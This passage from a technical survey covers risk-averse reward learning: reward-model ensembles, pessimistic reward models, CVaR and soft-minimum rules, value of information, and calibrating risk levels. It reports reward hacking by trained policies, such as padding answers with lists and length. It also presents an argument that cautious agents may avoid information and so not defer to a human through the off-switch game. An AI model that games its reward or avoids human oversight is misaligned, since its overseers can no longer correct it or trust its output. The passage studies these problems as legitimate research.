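Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences later that year and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed between models of the same size. They then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. They could then compare five-member ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

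The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out preferences, with standard deviations of about one percentage point or less. They disagreed much more about the responses that optimization selected. When two of the largest models each chose the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared pretraining and 26% if they did not. Models with the same pretraining also scored each other's choices too highly. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed therefore understates the uncertainty.

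The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen response to one from the starting model. The ensembles differed in pretraining, and each response was chosen from 64 summaries or 32 dialogue responses.

| Scoring rule | Summaries, 220M | Summaries, 3B | Dialogue, 220M | Dialogue, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 72.7% | 77.9% |
| Mean | 72.1% | 90.0% | 75.2% | 81.6% |
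| Median | 71.5% | 88.9% | 74.9% | 79.8% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 74.8% | 79.7% |
| Minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 74.1% | 79.2% |

Every rule beat the single model, but the cautious rules beat the mean only when the task was summarization and the reward models were the smallest. Most of the benefit over the single model therefore came from averaging. Coste and colleagues similarly found the clearest advantage for caution when small models had learned from very noisy labels.

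Reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty is a harder test, and it did not clearly favor caution either. With the smallest reward models and the weakest penalty used for them, optimizing the mean of an ensemble whose members differed in pretraining led to higher evaluation scores than optimizing the mean minus the standard deviation (−0.82 versus −0.96 on summaries, and 1.22 versus 0.64 on dialogue). When the members differed only in fine-tuning, the mean minus the standard deviation led to higher scores on both tasks.

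Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for patterns the policies had learned in training. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected dialogue responses contained lists. After training on the ensemble's mean, about half of the policy's responses did. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the members rewarded these changes, so the ensemble did too. The researchers note that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

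### Looking for the candidates that an ensemble lacks

Reward models can share an error that the data do not support. If preferred and rejected responses contain lists equally often, a reward model that does not reward lists would fit the data just as well, but training with different random seeds may never produce it. Later methods search for such reward functions instead of relying on random variation to produce them.

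Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune a single reward model to be pessimistic. In each round, a language model generates several responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks its favorite. Training then lowers the favorite's score relative to a reference response, while a second term keeps the reward model accurate on the preference data:

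$$\min_r\;\Big(\rho(\pi_r,r)-\rho(\pi_{\text{ref}},r)\Big)+c\,L(r)$$

Here $\pi_r$ is the policy that picks the favorite under $r$, $L(r)$ is the prediction loss on the comparisons, and $c$ sets how much the fit matters. If an overrated feature has no support in the data, lowering its score doesn't increase $L$. But if people preferred longer answers for bad reasons, lowering the score of long answers does increase $L$, and nothing in the comparisons shows that the score should be lowered anyway.

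The researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters to summarize online posts, and another language model compared the results with human summaries:

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a collapse, but the pessimistic one did not. The best results with the two models were almost the same, so on this task pessimism replaced the penalty without clearly improving on it. Combining pessimism with the penalty made the policy too cautious. The benefit was larger when the policy had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Training with the pessimistic reward led to a score of 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary training with a KL penalty. The same language model had labeled the preferences and supplied the final scores,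 so the true reward was known and probably easy to learn.

Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, apply a similar idea to models that predict which of two responses people will prefer, rather than scoring each response. Their adversary can choose any preference function that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. They show that this set of functions can also be too broad. The policy competes against an opponent, and if people always prefer response A to B but nobody has judged C, the adversary settles every unknown comparison in the opponent's favor.

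If the policy gives C with probability $q$ and A otherwise, it wins $q/2$ of the time against an opponent that always gives C, and $(1-q)/2$ of the time against one that always gives A. Its guaranteed win rate is highest at $q=1/2$, so a cautious policy gives C, an unjudged response, half the time. If the opponent is restricted to responses that the data cover, the policy always gives A. The practical algorithms approximate this restriction. They train the preference model against the policy and penalize the model for departing from the original predictions on the preference data.

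The experiments used summaries and dialogue, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge. P3O, the method based on preferences, beat three methods without pessimism in 63–66% of summary comparisons. In dialogue, a standard policy-gradient method ended up formatting nearly every response as a list, and its responses were 40–50% longer than P3O's. P3O stayed closer to the preference data in both format and length, so the search for unfavorable preference functions appears to counter the kind of error that the 2023 ensembles shared. However, neither this study's main experiments nor those of Xu and colleagues included an ensemble, so we don't know how much better the search is than a diverse set of models.

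The guarantees for both methods assume that the true reward or preference function is among those the adversary can choose. Searching a whole class of networks makes this more plausible than relying on five samples, but the theorems do not prove it.

### Measuring how unfamiliar a response is

Another approach estimates uncertainty from the preference data and the response itself. Like Zhang and colleagues' adversarial method, a Bayesian last-layer model keeps the reward model's embedding $e(x,y)$ fixed and treats the last layer's weights $\phi$ as uncertain, but it gives them a normal posterior instead of an ellipsoid. If the weights have covariance $S$, the variance of the reward is

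$$e(x,y)^\top S\,e(x,y)$$

As with the ellipsoid, the uncertainty is largest in directions the comparisons did not cover. Hahami and colleagues favor this approach because it needs only one pass through the network and because a normal posterior makes the variance penalty exact.

The posterior includes many weightings that a small ensemble would miss, but it cannot add a feature. If the embeddings of a correct answer and a subtly wrong one are identical, every choice of $\phi$ gives the two answers the same reward. A Wasserstein set over the weights has the same limitation, however large its radius.

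*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) draws on random network distillation, in which one network learns to imitate a fixed random network, and large prediction errors indicate that an input is unfamiliar. The paper proves that a penalty based on such errors improves on ordinary best-of-$n$ sampling in simple linear and two-layer models. It presents these models as an aid to intuition, not as a realistic account of language models.

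Limiting how far a policy moves is a poor substitute for being cautious about the reward, because reward models can disagree even about responses close to familiar ones. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) first trained models on fixed preference data, keeping some closer to their starting point than others, and then optimized them further against a learned reward. The models kept closer showed more reward hacking. Their responses were less varied and lay in a narrow part of the reward model's training data, yet an ensemble of reward models disagreed more about them.

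### Calibration when nobody observes the true reward

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, a posterior over reward functions is calibrated if statements such as "this policy returns at least 5 with 90% probability" hold 90% of the time. In a simulation, researchers can draw many true reward functions and count how often such statements hold, as Brown and Niekum did for their percentile bound. In practice there is one true reward function and nobody observes it, so researchers have to test its consequences.

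The usual test uses held-out preferences. Averaging over the posterior gives the predicted chance that a person prefers $A$ to $B$:

$$\sum_i p_i\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_i(A)-R_i(B))}}$$

These predictions can be perfectly calibrated even when the posterior has far too much or too little uncertainty about the reward. Suppose one posterior puts all its probability on $A$ and $B$ being equally good, while another gives equal probability to $A$ being four points better than $B$ and four points worse. Both imply that a person will choose $A$ half the time. A risk-averse agent should treat the two cases very differently, since only the second involves uncertainty about the reward.

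Repeated answers can distinguish the two cases. If two people with the same reward function compare the same pair, they will agree half the time in the first case but about 96% of the time in the second, because one of the large gaps must be real. A dataset with only one answer per pair can't show how often people agree.

Hahami and colleagues recommend training on how confident annotators are, since ordinary labels don't distinguish a 51% preference from a 99% preference. They suggest using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted and stated probabilities. The confidence ratings probably matter more than the choice of score, because the logarithmic loss that reward models normally use is also lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are accurate. Better predictions of individual choices still wouldn't show how much of the uncertainty is about the reward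 function.

Held-out preferences also come from the same kinds of responses as the training data. The 25 reward models in the 2023 study would all have passed a test on held-out preferences, and they diverged only after optimization. A more relevant test would collect new comparisons of the optimized policy's responses. Even then, people who overlook something in training will overlook it in the test too. In Merker and colleagues' example, the person who pays little attention to how close the mug comes to a human would produce test demonstrations that confirm the robot's mistake.

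### Stand-ins for the true reward

Because of these difficulties, most studies treat a stronger model's scores as the true reward. This larger "gold" reward model can score any response, however far the policy has moved, so researchers can use it to detect overoptimization. But it may share the errors of the reward models being studied. Eisenstein and colleagues compared an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the ensemble with a prompted language model that was not trained on them. They found more reward hacking when they used the prompted model.

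A separately trained judge can have the same weakness. In Gupta and colleagues' dialogue experiment, P3O won only 33% of its comparisons with a method that gave much longer responses, more than half of which contained lists. P3O's win rate rose sharply when the researchers asked the judge to value conciseness as well as helpfulness. The result therefore depended on whether the judge's instructions addressed verbosity, which the experiment was meant to detect.

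The best recent evidence that disagreement between reward models is informative comes from Banerjee and colleagues, whose variance-weighted training made Qwen2.5-7B much less likely to get worse. Their theory rules out a shared error, but their experiment, which used a separate reward model as the truth, did not. How a rule uses the disagreement also matters. In their simulations with 50 responses, subtracting the full variance from each score raised the chance of making the policy worse from 16% to 29%, probably because it penalized good responses with uncertain scores too heavily.

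### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies compares the mean, CVaR, the soft minimum and the minimum on one reward-model ensemble under strong optimization. The 2023 experiments omitted CVaR and the soft minimum. Montero and colleagues compared the soft minimum with the mean, the minimum and a variance penalty, but applied them to known grading criteria. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR for rewards with heavy tails but do not test it. The reasons for preferring one intermediate rule to another in language-model training therefore come from theory and from experiments in other settings.

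A useful comparison would need more than five reward models to tell CVaR from the minimum. With 20 models, CVaR over the worst 20% would average the lowest four scores. The developer might not have to train a separate policy for each rule, because Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the starting model's responses are enough to predict the result of ideal training. If a rule combines the ensemble's scores into $\tilde r(y)$, the gain in true reward is

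$$\mathrm{Cov}\left(r^*(y),\ \frac{e^{\tilde r(y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\tilde r(y)/\beta}\big]}\right)$$

where the covariance and the expectation run over responses from the starting model. A developer could score one set of responses with the ensemble and a gold model, then insert each rule in turn. In their experiments, estimates of this kind usually settled within 1,000 responses per prompt. They converged more slowly when $\beta$ was small, which is where optimization is strongest and the choice of rule should matter most.

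## How caution interacts with learning and asking

So far, each rule has scored a policy as though the posterior would stay the same until the task ended. Many agents can ask a person questions during the task, and a good answer can supply information that their candidate reward functions lack. But an agent that maximizes CVaR can have a reason to refuse an answer even if getting it carries no penalty.

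### A free answer that the agent would pay to avoid

Suppose an agent has four equally probable candidate reward functions and maximizes CVaR over the worst half of the posterior. A safe action returns 2 under all four. A risky action returns 0 under the first candidate and 5 under the other three. The worst half for the risky action consists of the 0 and one of the 5s, so the action scores 2.5. The agent takes it because the safe action scores only 2.

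Now someone offers to say truthfully whether the true reward function is among the first two candidates or the last two. If the answer is "last two", the risky action is certain to return 5, so the agent takes it. If the answer is "first two", the risky action returns 0 or 5 with equal probability. The worst half of those outcomes is the 0, so the agent switches to the safe action, which returns 2. An agent that hears the answer therefore gets 2, 2, 5 and 5 under the four candidates, and the worst half averages 2. Without the answer, the worst half averages 2.5, so the agent would beforehand give up as much as 0.5 points to avoid hearing it.

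The agent changes its plan because the answer shrinks the tail it averages over. The answer rules out half of the posterior, and the worst half of what remains is only a quarter of the original. This agent has lost nothing, unlike the earlier CVaR agent, which abandoned its plan halfway because it ignored what it had already lost. As *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) points out, new information is enough to make the original plan look wrong.

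This is called time inconsistency, and it can take a starker form. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) describes a decision maker who will consider one option riskier than another in every situation that could arise tomorrow, but considers it less risky today. With the same four candidates and the same question, two plans are enough to produce this:

| Plan | Returns under the four candidates | CVaR now | After "first two" | After "last two" |
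|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 3, 5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1, 1, 4, 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The agent prefers plan A now, although it can work out that it will prefer plan B whatever the answer is.

### Which rules welcome free answers

An agent that maximizes the mean never has a reason to avoid a free answer. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out the standard result, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. If $y$ is the answer, then

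$$\sum_y P(y)\,\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\rho(\pi,R)\mid y\big]\;\ge\;\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\rho(\pi,R)\big]$$

The agent could ignore the answer and keep its original policy, which would make the two sides equal. Choosing the best policy after each answer therefore cannot lower the left-hand side. The proof works because the overall mean is the average of the means after each answer, a property that CVaR lacks.

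The soft minimum does have a similar one. If each candidate determines what the answer will be, the terms of the sum can be grouped by answer:

$$e^{-S_\tau/\tau}=\sum_y P(y)\,e^{-S_\tau(y)/\tau}$$

Here $S_\tau(y)$ is the soft minimum after answer $y$. Raising any $S_\tau(y)$ raises $S_\tau$, so an agent that keeps the same temperature cannot lose by choosing again after a free answer. If it has already collected rewards whose value it doesn't know, it must also keep the adjusted weights described earlier. The minimum has this property too. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) cites a result that explains why CVaR does not. Among coherent rules that depend only on the distribution of returns, only the mean and the worst case can be calculated from their own values at later stages. This result doesn't apply to the soft minimum because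 the soft minimum is not coherent.

The table gives each rule's score for the plan the agent will actually follow in the original example. A full answer identifies the true reward function.

| Rule | No answer | "First two" or "last two" | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.75 | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| CVaR, tail 50% | 2.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Soft minimum, τ = 2 | 2.33 | 2.98 | 3.75 |
| Minimum | 2 | 2 | 2 |

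The CVaR agent would give up 0.5 points to avoid the partial answer and 1 point to get the full one. A full answer lets an agent get the best available return under every candidate reward function, so no rule that respects dominance can count it as a loss. Under such a rule, an agent can have reason to avoid an answer only if it leaves some uncertainty. The minimum never makes an answer look harmful, but in this example it gives the agent no reason to give up points for one, although a full answer would raise the mean return from 2 to 4.25.

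### Keeping to the plan, or nesting the caution

The CVaR agent can avoid reversals by choosing a complete plan at the start, including what to do after each answer, and keeping to it. In the example, the best complete plan is to take the risky action whatever the answer, which scores 2.5, so the answer makes no difference. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) proves a related result for agents that maximize the lowest expected return over a set of distributions. Free information can hurt such an agent if the agent has to act on it, but not if the agent can commit to ignoring it.

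Commitment can force the agent to make a choice that its own rule, applied afresh, would reject. After hearing "first two", it must accept an even gamble between 0 and 5 when it could have 2 for certain. In effect, it has to raise its tail fraction from 50% to at least 83%. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) describes the same adjustment for risks that come from chance. In the paper's example, the tail fraction has to rise from 10% to 100% after an unlucky event, so the agent must then act as if it were risk-neutral.

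Committed plans are also harder to compute, because time inconsistency prevents a planner from solving the last stage first and working backwards. The linear program behind BROIL would still work for a single question if it used a separate set of visit counts for each possible answer, but ten yes-or-no questions in a row would require 1,024 sets for the final stage alone.

The other remedy is to nest the rule. The agent works out the best CVaR it can get after each answer, and then takes the CVaR of those numbers:

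$$\mathrm{CVaR}_y\Big[\max_\pi\,\mathrm{CVaR}\big(\pi\mid y\big)\Big]$$

In the example, the agent can get 2 after "first two" and 5 after "last two", so the worse half of these possibilities scores 2. With nesting, the agent predicts its own behavior correctly and never reverses a plan. But refusing the answer still scores higher, at 2.5, so nesting does not make the agent more willing to hear it.

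Nesting also compounds the caution. If an answer is coming, the nested rule scores committing to the risky action at 0 instead of 2.5, even though the action's returns are the same. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains that nested CVaR at 50% assumes the worst half of the possible transitions at every step. After five yes-or-no answers with even odds, the agent is in effect planning for about 3% of the original posterior. The number of updates therefore implicitly sets the risk level, much as the number of samples does for the minimum. In a simulation by Gagne and Dayan, an agent with a nested tail fraction of 10% accepted a certain loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

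### Tossing a coin

An agent that cannot ask can sometimes hedge by acting at random. In an example from Iskandar, one action returns 1 in one state and −1 in the other, and a second action does the reverse. If the states are treated as two candidate reward functions, each action has a minimum return of −1. Choosing between the actions with a fair coin gives an average return of 0 under both candidates, which raises the minimum to 0.

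A single run still returns either 1 or −1. The toss protects the agent only if it can toss again for each of many runs. If the agent makes a hundred deliveries and tosses before each one, its average return will usually be within 0.2 of zero, whichever candidate reward function is true. If it tosses once and repeats the same action a hundred times, it gets 1 every time or −1 every time.

Whether tossing a coin improves CVaR depends on whether the agent averages over the toss or counts it as part of the risk. In the yard with two shortcuts, the toss raised CVaR over the worst tenth from −40 to −15 because the calculation averaged over it under each candidate reward function. If the toss counts as part of the risk, the robot has a 10% chance of scoring −40, as it does with either shortcut alone, so CVaR stays at −40. More generally, Shapiro and Li note that the risk measured by CVaR is concave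 in the probabilities, so mixing two gambles cannot make it lower than the risk of the safer one. Averaging over the toss is reasonable for many small deliveries, but much less so for one irreversible act.

An agent that randomizes must also commit to the result. After the coin toss, the chosen action again has a minimum of −1, while another toss would score 0. An agent that reapplied its rule after each toss would therefore keep tossing until the loss from delay outweighed the benefit of another toss.

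### The case for asking before hedging

Rohin Shah's objection to settling on the expected reward function while the agent can still learn applies equally to settling on a cautious compromise. It also fits the hope of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that their Lavaland robot would ask its designer instead of avoiding gold. The yard shows how much asking can gain. If the robot asks whether the soil is a flower bed, it can take the shortcut when the answer is no and the detour when it is yes:

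| Rule | Best route without asking | Ask, then choose |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 9.3 |
| CVaR, tail 50% | 3 | 8.6 |
| Minimum | 3 | 3 |

Even if asking a question lowered the robot's score by 4 points, its mean score would be 5.3, higher than for any route chosen without asking. But a robot that maximizes the minimum would not give up even a hundredth of a point to ask, so a designer who wants it to ask first needs a different rule for deciding whether to ask.

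The argument assumes that waiting is safe, that the owner knows the answer, and that the owner can give it before the robot has to act. It also assumes that at least one candidate treats the soil as special, since otherwise the robot would not know what to ask about.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) bases an argument for human control on the value of asking. A robot can act, switch itself off for a return of 0, or propose the action and let a person approve or reject it. Neth illustrates this with Stuart Russell's example of a robot deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking has an average value of 10. Alice would approve 60% of the time, and the bookings she approves would have an average value of 30, so proposing the booking has an average value of 18.

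Neth objects that agents that give extra weight to bad cases sometimes avoid information, so they may not defer to people. This cannot happen in the original game, because Alice approves the booking exactly when it is good for her. Proposing it therefore yields the better of booking and doing nothing under every candidate reward function, so every rule that respects dominance allows it. The objection applies only when Alice's answer is inconclusive, as people's answers often are.

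Neth also objects that Alice's answer may be wrong. Suppose the booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, and the robot must follow Alice's answer. Booking without asking averages 40, and proposing the booking to Alice averages 40.5 if her answer is always right. Once her error rate exceeds about 1.2%, a robot that maximizes the mean books without asking. At an error rate of 2%, CVaR over the worst fifth of the candidates scores booking without asking at 0 and proposing at 2.4, so a cautious robot using this rule would still ask Alice.

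### Asking about second-best behavior

Mindermann and colleagues turned inverse reward design into a series of questions. In their example, Alice writes a reward function for a program that buys flights and adjusts it until the program picks the nonstop daytime flight for \$7. She dislikes overnight flights but forgets to penalize them, and her dislike can't be inferred from the final reward function because it only shows which flight she considers best.

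In active inverse reward design, Alice chooses between a few reward functions, none of which needs to be good. For example, one leads the program to a \$6 overnight flight and another to an \$8 daytime flight. Her choice shows how she ranks two flights that she would not normally buy. In another version, Alice sets the weights of a few features while the others stay fixed.

The method selects the question with the largest expected information gain:

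$$H(\text{answer})-\sum_i p_i\,H(\text{answer}\mid R_i)$$

$H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A question's score is the uncertainty about its answer, minus the part that comes from Alice's own inconsistency. A question she would answer at random under every candidate therefore scores zero.

Choosing questions by information gain can still lead an agent to ask the wrong one. With the four candidates from the beginning of this section, "first two or last two?" provides one bit, while "is it the first one?" provides 0.81 bits. But the one-bit question does not help an agent that maximizes the mean, and it makes a CVaR agent worse off. Asking about the first candidate raises the mean from 3.75 to 4.25, because that candidate is the only one under which the safe action is better.

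Mindermann and colleagues tested their method on flight shopping and on a grid where the agent had to approach some objects and avoid others. They simulated Alice's answers and measured regret in 100 new environments after each of 20 questions. Small sets of reward functions, even when chosen at random, led to lower regret than the original method after as few as five questions. The original method did better at first because letting Alice choose from all the reward functions quickly identifies the best behavior, but it reveals little about other behavior. Selecting questions by information gain did better than selecting them at random, and a quick step-by-step search worked as well as comparing 10,000 random questions.

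The researchers also used true reward functions that depended on products of features. Questions about simple weighted sums could still identify these functions if the candidate reward functions included such products. If they did not, asking more questions made the agent more confident in a wrong objective, and regret stayed high.

These experiments do not test hedging, because the agent always planned with the posterior mean. The simulated Alice also made errors at exactly the rate the method assumed. As with lava, the method could learn nothing about a feature missing from the training environment.

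### Planning cautiously while the answers come in

In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Panagiotis Liampas addressed the missing features by asking about environments the agent meets during deployment. The method collects these environments in batches and selects one question for each batch, which the person answers separately for each environment. Until the posterior settles, the agent plans with either the lowest sampled reward at each step or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

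Liampas compared this with active inverse reward design in a single environment, using the same question-selection method and simulated answers in both cases. The single-environment method came close to the best possible performance after about 50 answers but never fully identified the true reward function. The batch method identified it after 30 answers with four batches of five environments, and after 10 with batches of ten environments. When each new batch introduced features the agent had not seen, the batch method needed about 40 answers.

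The results for caution are less favorable. The cautious planner chose routes whose rewards varied less across the posterior than those chosen by a planner that maximized the mean, and with new features the variance was about half as large. But it also earned much less true reward while the posterior was uncertain. The gap closed only when the agent had almost identified the true reward function, and by then the mean planner was nearly optimal too. Liampas calls the tendency to stay in safe places and ignore the goal "blindness to success". The experiment measured average reward and variance but not how often either planner caused serious harm, so it shows how much reward caution loses more clearly than how much harm it prevents.

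### When a question is worth its price

Under both methods, the agent asks a preset number of questions, so it does not decide whether another question is worthwhile. Iskandar gives a criterion for this decision that works with any rule that assigns each plan a score. The agent calculates the score of its best plan with the answer, subtracts the score of its best plan without it, and asks the question if the difference exceeds the penalty for asking.

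Iskandar applies this to medical research, to decide whether to pay for more evidence before choosing between standard care and a drug that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. Full information would be worth about £329 per patient under a risk-neutral analysis with one reference distribution, but about £189 under a cautious rule that maximizes the lowest expected benefit across 12 combinations of evidence. If the information cost £250 per patient, it would be worth buying only under the risk-neutral analysis.

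Caution can also make an agent value an answer more. In the example with the two mirror-image actions, an agent that maximizes the minimum and cannot toss a coin would give up as many as 2 points for a full answer. An agent that maximizes the mean would give up at most 1, whatever probabilities it assigned to the two candidates. If the cautious agent can toss a coin, it would also give up at most 1, because the toss already provides part of the protection that the answer would provide.

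## Setting and adapting the risk level

Most of the route choices in the yard depend on the agent's risk level, as does how much a cautious agent will give up for an answer. Brown and colleagues let the user set this number, and the user's tolerance for risk determines the weight λ on expected return in their mixture with CVaR. Users need to know what the number means to choose it well.

### What a stated tolerance commits the robot to

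An agent with mixing weight λ gives up one point of mean return whenever this raises CVaR by more than

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

points. At λ = 0.5 it trades them one for one. At λ = 0.9 it holds out for 9 points of CVaR, and at λ = 0.98 for 49. With a 10% tail, the yard offers two such trades:

| Change of route | Mean given up | CVaR gained | CVaR gained per point of mean | Robot switches at |
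|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut to middle route | 0.6 | 30 | 50 | λ = 0.980 |
| Middle route to detour | 1.4 | 13 | 9.3 | λ = 0.903 |

Both switching points lie in the top tenth of the scale, so a moderate-sounding setting of 0.5 selects the detour. The switching points also depend on the tail fraction. If CVaR averages over the worst half of the posterior, the robot takes the middle route for any λ between about 0.13 and 0.82, including 0.5. A value of λ is therefore hard to interpret without the tail fraction.

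The temperature τ of the soft minimum is easier to ask about, because each temperature corresponds to a guaranteed return that the owner would accept in place of a given gamble. Suppose a plan will return either 0 or 10 with equal probability, depending on what the owner wants. If the owner would accept a guaranteed 4 instead, the temperature is about 12.2, and the robot in the yard takes the middle route. If the owner says 3.9, the temperature is 11.0 and the robot takes the detour. The robot's choice happens to switch between these two temperatures, but few people could answer to within a tenth of a point anywhere on the scale. The gamble must also be about what the owner wants, because a question about dice would measure aversion to ordinary chance, which the reward function may already include.

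### Choosing among behaviors

A designer can show the owner what the robot would do instead of asking for a number. Brown and colleagues solve their linear program for many values of λ and plot each policy's expected return against its CVaR. In a linear program with finitely many states and actions, the best policy changes only at a finite number of λ values, just as the robot's route changes only at 0.903 and 0.980. The designer can therefore list the distinct policies, as Brown and colleagues did for their grid of red and white cells, and let the owner choose one.

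Showing the owner of the yard three routes is better than asking for λ, since the owner can look at the routes and form an opinion. It also guards against the possibility, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge, that the optimized policy may not match people's intuitions about safe behavior. In their grid, the route produced by the most cautious setting of the absolute version still crossed a red cell, and an owner who saw it could have rejected it.

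The curve is computed from the posterior, so it can misstate the real trade-off. If the posterior gives the flower bed a probability of 1% when 10% would be right, the curve makes the shortcut look much safer than it is.

When the policy is a neural network, λ also affects how well training works. In the navigation task of Javed and colleagues, λ = 0 did worse than λ = 0.2 on both mean and CVaR. An exact solver could never produce this result, because with λ = 0 it would find the highest CVaR available. Training therefore failed to find the best policy, and the result is not evidence about whether the designer wanted too much caution. The designer should measure the mean and CVaR of every trained policy on fresh posterior samples, discard any policy that another beats on both, and choose from the rest regardless of the λ that produced them.

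### A required return instead of a weight

Some users know what they cannot afford to lose. The designer can then maximize the mean return subject to a floor $b$ on CVaR:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[\rho(\pi,R)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)\ge b$$

Russel and colleagues used the same form with the soft minimum, for an agent uncertain about its environment. With CVaR, the floor adds one linear constraint to the program that BROIL solves. If the robot in the yard must pick a single route and the tail is 10%, it takes the shortcut for any floor up to −40, the middle route for floors above −40 up to −10, and the detour for floors above −10 up to 3.

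The robot now chooses the middle route for a range of floors 30 points wide, in units of return, whereas it chose that route over less than a tenth of the scale for λ. The available behaviors are the same, because every policy that solves the constrained problem also maximizes the mixture for some λ. If the robot may randomize, it will take as much risk as the floor allows. With a floor of −20, it takes the shortcut a third of the time and the middle route otherwise, for a mean return of 4.6. This is acceptable only if it makes sense to average over the random choice, as in the earlier case of many small deliveries.

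A floor can also be impossible to meet. No route in the yard has a CVaR above 3, so a robot with a floor of 5 has no permitted plan, which gives it a clear reason to ask its owner. An agent that instead maximizes a weighted mixture always picks a plan, even if every plan is terrible.

Limiting the probability of failure works less well because, like the percentile rule, it doesn't account for the size of the failure. If failure means a return below zero, the robot takes the shortcut at a limit of 10% and the detour at a limit of 5%, but it never takes the middle route.

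Both constraints require returns with a meaningful zero and scale. A floor of −10 is useless if the designer could have added any constant to the returns under the tenth candidate.

### Calibrating on other tasks

Past tasks can supply the level if someone eventually found out how each one should have gone. Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues described in 2022, is a general method for this. The designer collects $n$ past yards whose owners have since said what the soil was, and works out what the robot would have done in each yard at several levels of caution. Let $L_i(\ell)$ be the loss in yard $i$ at level $\ell$, on a scale from 0 to $B$. The designer then picks the least cautious level for which

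$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\ell)+B\Big)\le\varepsilon$$

The extra $B$ allows for the worst possible loss in the next yard. If the next yard comes from the same source as the others, the expected loss there is at most $\varepsilon$.

Suppose the loss is 1 if the robot drives over a flower bed and 0 otherwise, and the owner will tolerate a 5% chance of that happening. With 99 past yards, the designer can accept a risk level at which the robot would have ruined up to four beds. With 19 yards, the designer can accept only a level at which it would have ruined none. With fewer than 19, no level is acceptable, because the extra $B$ alone exceeds the limit. Quantile risk control, from Jake Snell and colleagues in the same year, bounds percentiles and tail averages of the loss instead of its mean, which suits a designer who worries about rare severe cases.

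These methods are appealing because they do not require a correct posterior. Even if the robot's beliefs about soil are badly wrong, the designer can use the past yards to find how much caution makes up for the error. But the basic guarantee assumes that the loss never rises as the robot becomes more cautious. This assumption can fail because greater risk aversion sometimes leads an agent into unfamiliar situations. The designer would then need a version that corrects for having tested many risk levels.

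The guarantee is also an average over yards. If only 4% of yards have flower beds, a robot that drives over the flower beds in all of them still meets a 5% limit. The designer could calibrate only on yards with flower beds, but would have to know in advance to look for that kind of harm. And the method requires data on true outcomes. A company with thousands of delivery robots could collect this from complaints, but a developer who has only pairwise comparisons can calibrate only against more comparisons of the same sort.

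### How far the samples reach

The number of posterior samples limits which risk levels a designer can use. In the machine-replacement problem, 2,000 samples at α = 0.99 left 20 in the tail. That is enough if returns are normally distributed, because the standard error of the estimated CVaR is then about a tenth of the posterior's standard deviation.

Rare disasters are much harder to estimate. Suppose one candidate has a probability of 0.1% and gives a return of −1,000, while every other return is close to zero. The true CVaR at α = 0.99 is then about −100. A set of 2,000 independent samples contains this candidate twice on average, and each appearance lowers the estimate by 50. The estimate therefore has a standard deviation of about 70. In 14% of such sets, the candidate does not appear and the estimated CVaR is close to zero.

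In small ensembles, CVaR reduces to the minimum. With ten equally weighted reward models, this happens at every α from 0.9 up. CVaR also equalled the minimum over the 20 samples in the TrashBot experiment, so raising α further would have changed nothing. A designer needs 400 samples to have 20 in a 5% tail.

*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) uses the risk level α to set the number of samples. Before each round of planning, the agent draws $1/(1-\alpha)$ models from the posterior, rounded up. At α = 0.99 this means 100 samples, and whenever $1/(1-\alpha)$ is a whole number, the estimated CVaR is the lowest sampled value. At α = 0 the agent draws one sample and acts as if it were true, which is known as Thompson sampling. The link between sample size and caution, which the earlier sections treated as a hidden setting, is deliberate here. The random variation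 in such a small sample also makes the agent try different actions, which helps it learn.

A guarantee for a whole policy can demand far more samples than its headline level suggests. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, apply a percentile rule at every step, for an agent with known rewards and uncertain transitions. They prove that if the agent wants its policy's true value to reach the calculated value in all $S$ states with probability $1-q$, it can use the percentile

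$$\bar q=1-(1-q)^{1/S}$$

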